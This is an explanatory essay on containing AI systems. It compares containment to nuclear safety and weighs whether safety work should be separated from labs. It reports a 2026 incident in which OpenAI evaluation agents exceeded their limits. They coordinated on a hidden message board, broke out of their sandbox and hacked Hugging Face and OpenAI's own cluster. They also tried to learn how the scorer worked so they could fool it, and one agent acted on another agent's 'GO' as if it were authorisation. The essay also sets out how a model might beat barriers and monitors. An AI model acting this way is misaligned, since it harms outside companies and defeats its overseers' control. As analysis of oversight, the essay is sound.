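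The change from fusion to fission matters because a fusion machine does not work unless it holds its fuel together, which gives its builders a strong reason to get containment right, whereas a fission reactor can run without a containment building. The reactors at Chernobyl generated electricity for years without a standard one, and the consequences became clear only when there was an accident.

AI is more like fission in this respect. A model with free access to the internet and the company's email is, if anything, more useful than one without. Commercial pressure alone is unlikely to produce good containment, so somebody outside the lab may have to require it. That does not mean somebody outside should build and run it. The NRC requires American utilities to contain their reactors but leaves the utilities to do it themselves.

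Russell's objection to adding safety later is clearest in his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He called the phrase "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap", because it suggests that AI systems simply arrive and safety researchers then work on them. He compared this to having to make the contents of an alien spaceship safe after it lands. An independent containment company would be in a somewhat similar position, and the developer would also have commercial secrets to protect. Russell would prefer developers to build AI from parts they understand, so that they could analyse the whole system as engineers analyse a nuclear plant or an aeroplane.

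Russell criticised the way researchers divide up the problem on the same grounds in an earlier essay for Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas. AI researchers had followed economics and operations research in taking a machine's goal as given and working only on how to achieve it. When the results were bad, they could blame the goal rather than the machine. He thought that a machine should learn what people want as well as how the world works. A lab that trained models while another company worried about what they might do would have much the same excuse.

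He does give outsiders some of the work. In the 2024 talk he proposed "red lines", plainly unacceptable acts such as a system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems would not cross these lines. An off switch and a detector that nobody could remove would be the backup.

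To enforce such rules, Russell suggested proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program's producer attaches a mathematical proof that the program obeys certain rules. The computer that receives the program checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it, and runs the program only if the proof is valid. This check does not rely on trust in the producer or any certifying authority. The developer therefore does the hard part of the safety work, and the hardware's owner or maker does the checking.

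This works only if the rules are exact. A programmer can define precisely what it means to stay out of certain files, but would have much more trouble defining what counts as advice to a terrorist. Russell himself complains that the companies have chosen a kind of technology that nobody can make high-confidence statements about.

He also called for "AI safety companies" on a scale comparable to the existing labs, by which he meant companies that would produce provably safe AI of their own. In his account, government safety institutes act as gatekeepers and do not produce AI. His scheme allows for separate checkers and more careful builders, but has no obvious place for a company that specialises in containing other developers' models.

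Someone who favours specialists could answer that much of what Russell describes is alignment, which a lab has to do during training, whereas an air gap works on any model and requires no knowledge of its weights. This is fair for a fully isolated model, but few customers want a model that nobody can reach. Deciding which connections are safe takes a good understanding of what the model can do, just as designing a containment building takes a good understanding of the reactor. A specialist would depend on the lab for that information, and the lab might be reluctant to give it.

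Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety, which Hatz also covers, suggests when such sharing works. Ding studied American efforts, some of which failed, to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety. More complex safety technologies required more cooperation and trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. He applies this to possible AI versions of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rival governments have more to hide from each other than a lab and its contractor do, but Ding's findings still suggest that a lab could buy a simple lock from outside more easily than a monitoring system that has to understand the model's behaviour.

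A second organisation also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Nuclear liability law often channels claims to a plant's operator, and Cristian Trout has examined it as a precedent for AI catastrophes. If a lab trained a badly misaligned model and a containment company then let it escape, each could blame the other, and it is not obvious which would count as the operator. A legislature could name one of them in advance, but that organisation would presumably want control over the other's work.

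Better containment could even encourage recklessness. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races by combining features of arms races and patent races. Hatz reports their finding that investment in safety can increase risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Similarly, a lab that had hired a respected containment firm might feel free to run a more dangerous system.

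### Holding in something that can plan

Engineers can work out the highest pressure that a broken pipe is likely to cause in a reactor, add a margin, and build the containment walls to withstand it. Unlike steam, a capable model might look for weak points in its containment, wait for a better moment, or persuade somebody to let it out.

Russell told the World Economic Forum that the difficulty was retaining power, forever, over something more powerful than you, which he called "a good trick if you can do it". He was not then very worried about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, because he thought language models had difficulty planning far ahead. By late 2026, though, models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In an earlier conversation, Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, he had considered what would happen if superintelligent systems arrived before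 anyone knew how to control them. He thought that if people were lucky, containment would hold and the episode would serve as a lesson, much as Chernobyl had taught the importance of containing nuclear reactions.

Defence in depth gives less protection against a model that can plan than against a reactor accident. In an accident, three independent barriers that each fail 1 time in 100 will all fail together only 1 time in a million. But if a model can attack the barriers one at a time, retry each without limit and keep its progress, it needs on average 100 attempts per barrier, or 300 in all, which a program could make in an afternoon.

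The defenders' best hope is to notice the failed attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt on a barrier succeeds, and c the chance that a failed attempt alerts a guard, who then shuts the model down. The chance that the model gets past one barrier before a guard stops it is:

p / (p + (1 − p) · c)

If p is 0.01 and guards notice 1 failure in 100, the model has about a 50% chance of passing each barrier and about a 1 in 8 chance of passing all three. If guards notice 1 failure in 10, the barriers are no stronger, but the model's chance of passing each one falls to about 9% and its chance of passing all three falls to about 1 in 1,300. The formula doesn't account for the model learning from its failures or guessing which attempts would go unnoticed, either of which would improve its chances.

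Much of the protection against a system that plans therefore comes from watching it and being willing to stop it. The nuclear industry has experience with this, but against thieves, saboteurs and governments that cheat. Armed guards and IAEA inspectors are a closer precedent for containing a capable model than a reactor's concrete dome.

Customers also want different things from the two technologies. Electricity customers need only the reactor's heat. In most reactors, that heat passes through the walls of metal tubes into a separate supply of water, which drives the turbine, while the radioactive water stays inside. A model's customers want its text, code and actions, which are also the means by which it can do harm. To release only the useful output, someone has to be able to tell it from the harmful output.

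In the 2024 talk, Russell suggested making that opening much narrower. His "formal oracle" would only choose the next correct step in a mathematical argument. It could tell people only what follows from the information they gave it, so it could not lie to them. Russell thinks such systems would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still worth a great deal. They would be less useful for tasks such as answering a company's email.

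His larger hope is for machines that would not try to escape. In what he calls an assistance game, a machine tries to serve a person's interests but is uncertain what they are. Suppose a step has a 60% chance of making the machine's owner 10 units better off and a 40% chance of making the owner 10 units worse off. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 units on average. If the machine instead lets the owner switch it off, and the owner knows whether the step would help, the owner will allow a helpful step, gaining 10 units, and prevent a harmful one, losing nothing. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 units on average, which gives the machine a reason not to disable the off switch. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain what the owner's interests are, and weakens if the owner's judgement is poor. This approach is a form of alignment, so whoever trains the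 model would have to carry it out.

Splitting up a lab will not help contain a system that can outwit any guard, because neither the lab nor a specialist could contain it. Who does the containing matters most for models that could do serious damage but could not defeat competent people watching them.

### Chicago Pile-1

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, use a different piece of nuclear history. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what was arguably the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It contained about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium dioxide and 45,000 blocks of graphite, enclosed in a rubber cube with no containment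 building. High school dropouts waiting to be drafted into the military stacked the materials. Arthur Compton, the professor who hosted the experiment, avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and grows if each is larger. On 2 December, Fermi announced that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off, then had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches. Each generation was now 1.0006 times as large as the one before. As Fermi expected, the radioactivity kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000 times before he shut the reactor down.

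At a factor of 1.0006, one doubling takes ln 2 / 0.0006, or about 1,155 generations, so an average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. The reaction was this slow because about 0.65% of the neutrons come out late, from fragments that may take seconds to decay. Fermi knowingly kept the factor well below roughly 1.0065, above which the reaction could have grown without those late neutrons, far too fast for anyone to reach the controls.

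Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that understanding prevented a disaster and that "safety theater" would not have. Inspectors with rulebooks could have helped little if nobody had known what was happening inside the reactor. In their view, nobody understands how AI works nearly as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. If they are right, a containment organisation could have impressive premises and strict procedures and still not know what it was guarding against.

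The story is weaker evidence against containment itself. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Fermi could have been wrong, and they give an example of physicists who were. The Castle Bravo bomb test had three times its expected yield because its designers did not realise that one kind of lithium in the fuel would react. A similar surprise in 1942 might have made part of Chicago uninhabitable. At Three Mile Island the operators misunderstood their reactor, and the containment building protected the public. Containment is most useful when people misunderstand what they are running, so developers who know little about how their models work need it more than Fermi did, though they will also find it harder to judge how strong it must be. Yudkowsky and Soares want them to work out the science before they build anything more powerful.

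### The lessons that researchers draw

The split between enrichment and containment is not among the main nuclear lessons that researchers apply to AI. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works, found by searching academic databases and the web, that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. It sorts them into four areas: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

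The nearest thing to a nuclear custodian was proposed in the Baruch Plan, which the American government put forward in 1946. Countries would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance, according to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues. The organisation would have both done the dangerous work and guarded the results, so the plan did not divide these jobs between separate bodies. Its failure is still relevant to proposals for a separate body to hold AI models. If only American labs had to hand their models over to an American custodian, other governments might see an attempt to lock in a lead.

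Much of the work on international institutions considers an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Most of the studies Hatz read stress the idea's limits. Software is harder to count than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, and there is less agreement about the danger than there was after Hiroshima.

Hatz finds the most optimism about domestic safety. Akash Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to follow a principle from nuclear regulation by showing that their work keeps particular risks below limits set beforehand. Several other writers want one outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents. Merlin Stein and colleagues would let private auditors inspect a company's governance and security under public supervision, while a public body evaluated the models that matter most for safety. The lab would still handle containment under this scheme.

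Russell argued for similarly strict rules in his interview with the World Economic Forum. AI companies were saying that it was hard to stop their systems from misbehaving, and OpenAI was proud that its latest model did so 29% less often than the one before. Russell said nobody would accept a nuclear plant operator explaining that it was "pretty difficult to get it to stop exploding". In his view, a company that cannot meet the rules should not release its system. This argument relies only on the view that a dangerous industry should have to show it is safe before it goes ahead, not on any resemblance between a model and uranium.

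Hatz defends nuclear comparisons on similar grounds, arguing that they give researchers a vocabulary for describing competition between states, provide warnings about failed policies, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, and a difference between them can be instructive. By that standard, the comparison with enrichment and containment is quite useful for finding out what would go wrong if a company were divided, though it is a poor guide to how to divide one. Asking why a model cannot be handed over like a cylinder of uranium quickly leads to the problems of copying and of testing before release.

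Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that nuclear comparisons do more harm than good, because pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work. AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. They would therefore rather learn from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used things.

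Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, examines how nuclear language has entered American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy, and that the American government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme to build it first would leave little of either. Talk of containment sounds calmer, but it can also mislead if it suggests that somebody already knows how to contain advanced AI.

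She does find one nuclear comparison useful. Just as an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, the head of a frontier lab can decide alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model comes later and less directly, when people misuse it, but both decisions rest with one person. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. A custodian with the power to refuse a release would add a second person to the lab's decision, which would make the role worth considering even if models were nothing like uranium.

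## Who works on containing AI systems today

Frontier AI labs do most of the work of containing their own models. They build the sandboxes, or closed test environments, in which a new model runs, and decide what it may connect to, who watches it and when to stop it. Cloud companies maintain many of the computers the models run on, governments test models and publish advice, and security firms and nonprofits help when a lab invites them. No public evidence suggests that any of these outside organisations runs the day-to-day containment of a frontier model.

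### The labs and the organisations around them

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Two of the common elements are security for model weights and restrictions intended to prevent unauthorised use of a model's dangerous abilities. Both are better suited to stopping a thief or a malicious customer than a model that tries to break out of its own test.

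The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company better than a C- for existential safety, the industry's weakest subject, and gave most a D or worse. Its reviewers judged the companies' efforts, including Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions for loss of control, "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the labs' reliance on monitoring because "detection is not prevention", a remark that fits the events of that summer fairly well. The grade is only a rough guide to how well the companies contain their models, because the institute has campaigned for slower AI development and the grade covers alignment as well as containment.

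California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and signed a binding agreement with the company. The agreement requires OpenAI's own internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to POLITICO reporting summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Cloud and data-centre operators are in a good position to help because model weights are usually stored in data centres. An operator can guard the building and keep one customer's machines apart from another's. But it generally can't tell whether a program on a lab's machines is doing what the lab wanted, and the lab has commercial reasons not to let it look. The weights also don't always stay in the data centre. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group that works on protecting frontier models,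 said that labs sometimes still kept weights on their researchers' own hardware and laptops.

Security firms advise the labs, sometimes only after something has gone wrong. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI worked with one such firm, CrowdStrike, to check OpenAI's understanding of a break-in that its own models had carried out. Part of the sandbox those models escaped from was another company's product, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. A lab can buy parts of its containment from suppliers, as a utility buys valves, but it still has to make the parts work together.

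In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes voluntary agreements with frontier labs to test their models before release. A presentation by NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, describes tests for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and work on good practice in AI security. The centre assesses what a model can do but does not take custody of it.

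Other governments have focused on securing the environments in which AI systems are tested. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, has guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a priority, along with ways of assessing the risk of losing control. Including secure infrastructure as a research priority suggests that specialists still have much to learn about building test environments that can contain AI systems.

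### The July 2026 incident

The best evidence on how these arrangements work in practice comes from ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI ran on its own models in the summer of 2026. Each of its 898 tasks requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran many agents at once, each a copy of a model with its own task, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. It also left off many of the safeguards it puts on its customers' models, to find out what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

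OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service, which gradually became a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the board, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

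On 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it stopped working. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps it found and later rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed. OpenAI says that the leaders of this response did not know about the board or see the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had come across it more than a month earlier. The warning failed to pass between teams in the same company, whereas at Chernobyl vital knowledge about the reactor had failed to pass between separate organisations.

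By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they ran programs on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Axios reports that they got into a user's account on another service too, which OpenAI did not name. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

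Hugging Face noticed the break-in and ended it without OpenAI's help. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported that this was days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the 17th, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate its own systems. It found the connection on the 20th and announced it on the 21st.

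Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been responsible for watching the test, and nobody was responsible for warning the companies the agents might attack. Hugging Face's standard defences against ordinary intruders did more to end the attack than anything at OpenAI, which had started it. A smaller company might not have noticed the attack.

OpenAI's main gap was in deciding where to apply safeguards it already had. The company runs monitors that search its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These covered many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had the benefit of hindsight when it improved its monitoring. OpenAI also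 found that giving a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

OpenAI has since clarified when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have had to justify continuing if the alert had counted as severe enough. The company also paused some of its training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*, it delayed the release of its Astra model and paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. A lab can evidently stop its own work even when the sacrifice is considerable,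 although OpenAI did so after its agents had broken into other companies.

Stronger containment would have addressed only part of the problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the episode was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and during an earlier training run some had earned good grades by searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools, which probably encouraged more of this behaviour. The people who set the grades in training, those who chose the test and those who guarded the network all contributed to the outcome, and a separate containment organisation would have controlled only the network's security.

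The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated itself and invited in a small outside team. Two of its members work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, rather than the two originally planned, and describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

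The team found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded, contrary to the usual account, that the agents had worked out the answers days before and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own report emphasises agents looking for answers online. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

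Three people produced the outside report. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and OpenAI's handling of the affair. The report therefore can't settle why the late May warning went no further or why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. Those questions matter most for deciding who should do containment work.

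OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they knew the report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for investigators with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes. If companies would not agree to this, the commenter thought, the law should require it after a sufficiently serious incident.

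METR has asked for much more access in future cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough inquiry, METR would like experiments that retrain a model without parts of its training data to see how its behaviour changes. Retraining would be expensive and would require the lab's help. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to let embedded examiners work inside the companies.

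California was the only investigator in the affair that did not need an invitation, because it could act under state law. Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, and the state sued the company on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The early warnings will presumably matter a great deal to that argument. A court can compel a company to produce documents and can impose penalties, but a lawsuit comes months after the event and can't stop a test while it is running.

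### Security levels for model weights

Labs have clearer standards for protecting weights from thieves than for keeping a model inside a test. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers a system could probably withstand. Level 1 keeps out amateurs. Level 2 keeps out professional criminals who are not making much effort against a particular target, and level 3 keeps out organised cybercrime groups and disloyal staff. Level 4 withstands most routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 withstands those states even when the system is one of their top priorities. A speaker in the conference talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* described the RAND report as very influential on the companies' own policies.

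In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and getting solidly to level 3. The most advanced might have started on parts of level 4, while some labs were much lower. The labs do not publish their levels, so this was an informed guess, and it is now a year and a half old. OpenAI has since said, in August 2026, that it was tightening access to its weights. Thiergart also pointed out that an engineer at Google had taken more than 500 of its documents about chip design, although many people regard Google as a leader in security.

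Thiergart thinks no lab can reach level 5 by itself, and that it would take cooperation between the labs, the largest cloud companies and the government. She and Phil Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In 2025 it aimed to give American labs the option of reaching level 5 within three years. The labs would still have to install the protections themselves, and Thiergart thought the work needed to happen within one or two years.

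America's national laboratories have long guarded secrets from foreign governments, but Thiergart doubts that a frontier lab could simply copy the government's methods. She thinks security clearances take too long, and many of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens. Telling researchers only what they need to know would slow the research too much, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She wants to adapt existing government practices where possible, and suggests offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach the higher levels.

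Companies may not want level 5 security even if they can achieve it. *Security* leaves open whether a lab could serve any customers from a level 5 system. If not, it would be very hard to persuade a commercial company to adopt one. A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, predicts that companies will probably abandon their current security plans because strong security is costly, and notes that their policies explicitly allow this. It recommends that they work towards level 5 as fast as they can. Failing that, it says they should be clearly more secure than their competitors, admit that rushing has made security bad, and try to coordinate so that no company bears the cost alone.

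RAND's levels also assume that the attacker is an outsider or a member of staff. In July the agents started inside, working on OpenAI's own machines. Thiergart wants labs to treat their models as a new kind of insider threat. That is a sensible extension of RAND's scheme, but it is awkward in practice. A company can screen staff before hiring them, limit what each of them sees and dismiss anyone it distrusts. These controls are harder to apply to a model, because a lab runs thousands of copies to get a lot of work done quickly, and a flaw in one copy is likely to be in all of them.

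### Whether containment is neglected, and whether it can work

People on AI safety forums have asked why alignment gets so much more effort than containment. Part of the reason is commercial, since alignment often improves the product and containment usually makes it less useful. The two efforts are also hard to compare fairly, because much of containment is ordinary computer security, which an entire industry already works on.

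The case for putting containment first is that nobody knows how long it will take to give a very capable model reliably good aims, and a model that is almost aligned might still do terrible damage. Containment can be useful before it is perfect. Removing a model's internet connection makes some kinds of harm much harder even if other routes stay open, and an engineer can check that the connection is gone more easily than anyone can check a model's aims. On this view, labs should contain their models now and use the time to work on alignment.

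Critics reply that a clever enough model could persuade people to release it. Supporters have suggested fairly practical defences, such as training staff to recognise manipulation, changing shifts often, and ensuring that the people who talk to the model cannot release it. A lab could also restrict the model to dry, factual answers. These measures would probably help against a model about as persuasive as a good salesman. But they all assume that the model has to persuade a person, and containment has to keep models apart from each other as well as from people. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

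Some agents on the board refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data, though no barrier made them do so. Whatever restraint they had learned in training compensated a little for the failing sandbox, which is a reason to be wary of treating containment as a substitute for alignment.

A contained model can still answer questions, which supporters think would be very valuable. But people have to act on the answers, and each use is another chance for something to go wrong. If each use carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 10% after 1,000 uses and 63% after 10,000. A popular product would reach 10,000 uses almost immediately. Containment this strong might be adequate for a research model that a few people consult occasionally, but far too weak for one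 that serves the public.

Thiergart's objection concerns systems far more capable than people. She says "we cannot contain ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, because no specification for a system could do it indefinitely. But she thinks strong containment could still stop such a model from immediately copying itself elsewhere or taking over its data centre, which would give people time to find something better. Like the people who want containment first, she wants labs to build it soon and does not expect it to replace alignment for good.

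They may disagree about how much time it would provide, which nobody knows. That time would also be much less useful if the lab used the contained model to build a stronger one, or if a competitor with weaker safeguards caught up. OpenAI had such a chance in early July, after the service that carried the message board failed and the security team began repairing it. The company rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

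## Arguments for and against separating safety work from capability work

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 after deciding for itself that it had repaired enough of the network. People who favour separation think a company should not make that kind of decision about its own models. Opponents reply that outsiders would often make worse decisions, because the people who trained a model know the most about it.

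### Judging one's own safeguards

The conflict-of-interest argument has three premises. A lab gains from releasing a model early, it would bear only part of any harm the model did, and the evidence about a model's safety can usually be read in more than one way. If all three are true, a lab will sometimes release a model that a neutral judge would hold back, even if everyone involved is honest.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and another month of work would remove the danger. The expected damage is $1 billion, and waiting would cost the lab $300 million in sales, so waiting is better for society as a whole. But if the lab expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, it expects to lose only $100 million by releasing now, so it does better to release. It would prefer to wait only if it expected to pay more than 30% of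 the damage. Strict liability could therefore achieve some of what separation would by making labs pay for more of the damage, although no company could pay its share of a large enough catastrophe.

The third premise gets some support from David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and quit in autumn 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic that his former colleagues were smart people who "try to make good choices", but that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He thought the failures this approach produces were growing more serious as the technology improved. People who have done well by releasing things and fixing them later will probably read doubtful evidence as a reason to release.

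Commercial interest does not always decide what AI labs do. Anthropic postponed a training run in November 2026, and OpenAI held back its Astra model after the Hugging Face attack. Both delays were voluntary, however, and the companies could have gone ahead.

An outside judge would have interests too. It would tend to refuse approval too often if it were blamed for accidents but got no credit for useful models, and too rarely if the lab paid it and could replace it. The argument therefore supports an independent judge with independent funding. It gives no reason to move the rest of the safety work, such as engineering the safeguards.

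Safety staff also depend on the lab for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny being the source of a press leak and write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The company answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

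Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the dismissals, but either way OpenAI both wrote the rules on dealing with outsiders and decided whether its safety staff had broken them. But the three want clear procedures, open debate and close work with outside experts, all of which OpenAI could allow without moving anyone. They do not ask for safety work to leave the company.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

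A second argument for separation concerns money and chips:

1. Safety and capability teams in a lab compete for the same computers and engineers.
2. When a deadline presses, managers favour the work that helps to meet it.
3. A safety team inside the company cannot make those managers keep an earlier promise.

If these premises hold, safety work needs a budget that the lab's managers cannot take away. One test case is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. *Introducing Superalignment* promised this work 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had obtained by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and folded its work into the company's wider research, as Goldman (2024) reported.

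*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave it a much smaller share in a budget revised every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. A 2026 New Yorker report, relayed by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1% or 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

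The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, a steady 5% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total after one year and about 0.6% after three. If the bulk was due in the fourth year, the team could have received 1% until the summer of 2026 without being able to show that anybody had broken the promise.

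OpenAI later told a group of US senators that it had always meant the promise to cover safety efforts across the company, and that it was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the announcement also limited the promise to aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. The team's researchers do not seem to have understood it as a promise to other teams.

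Under either reading, this episode supports the first and third premises. The team had to compete for chips, and it could not enforce the promise or even measure whether OpenAI had kept it. The second premise is less certain. Leike blamed "shiny products" for pushing safety aside. Most of Kahn's sources, however, said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. This left the team without the only member who had enough influence to argue for its budget. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. Deadlines may have mattered less than losing a leadership dispute, but a separate organisation would have protected the team better from both.

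Kahn's sources were anonymous, knew the story mostly from the team's side, and described only one team at one company. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources' account is still hard to dismiss, because it is specific and close to Leike's public complaints.

Despite the team's name, the end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team adds very little evidence about whether alignment research was losing resources. The team was small, and OpenAI had created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. A spokesperson described it as a support unit that explained that mission, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua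 Achiam, "chief futurist".

OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he thought neither OpenAI nor anyone else was ready for AI that could do most valuable work better than people. An in-house adviser can give that warning, but the company decides whether to keep the adviser's team.

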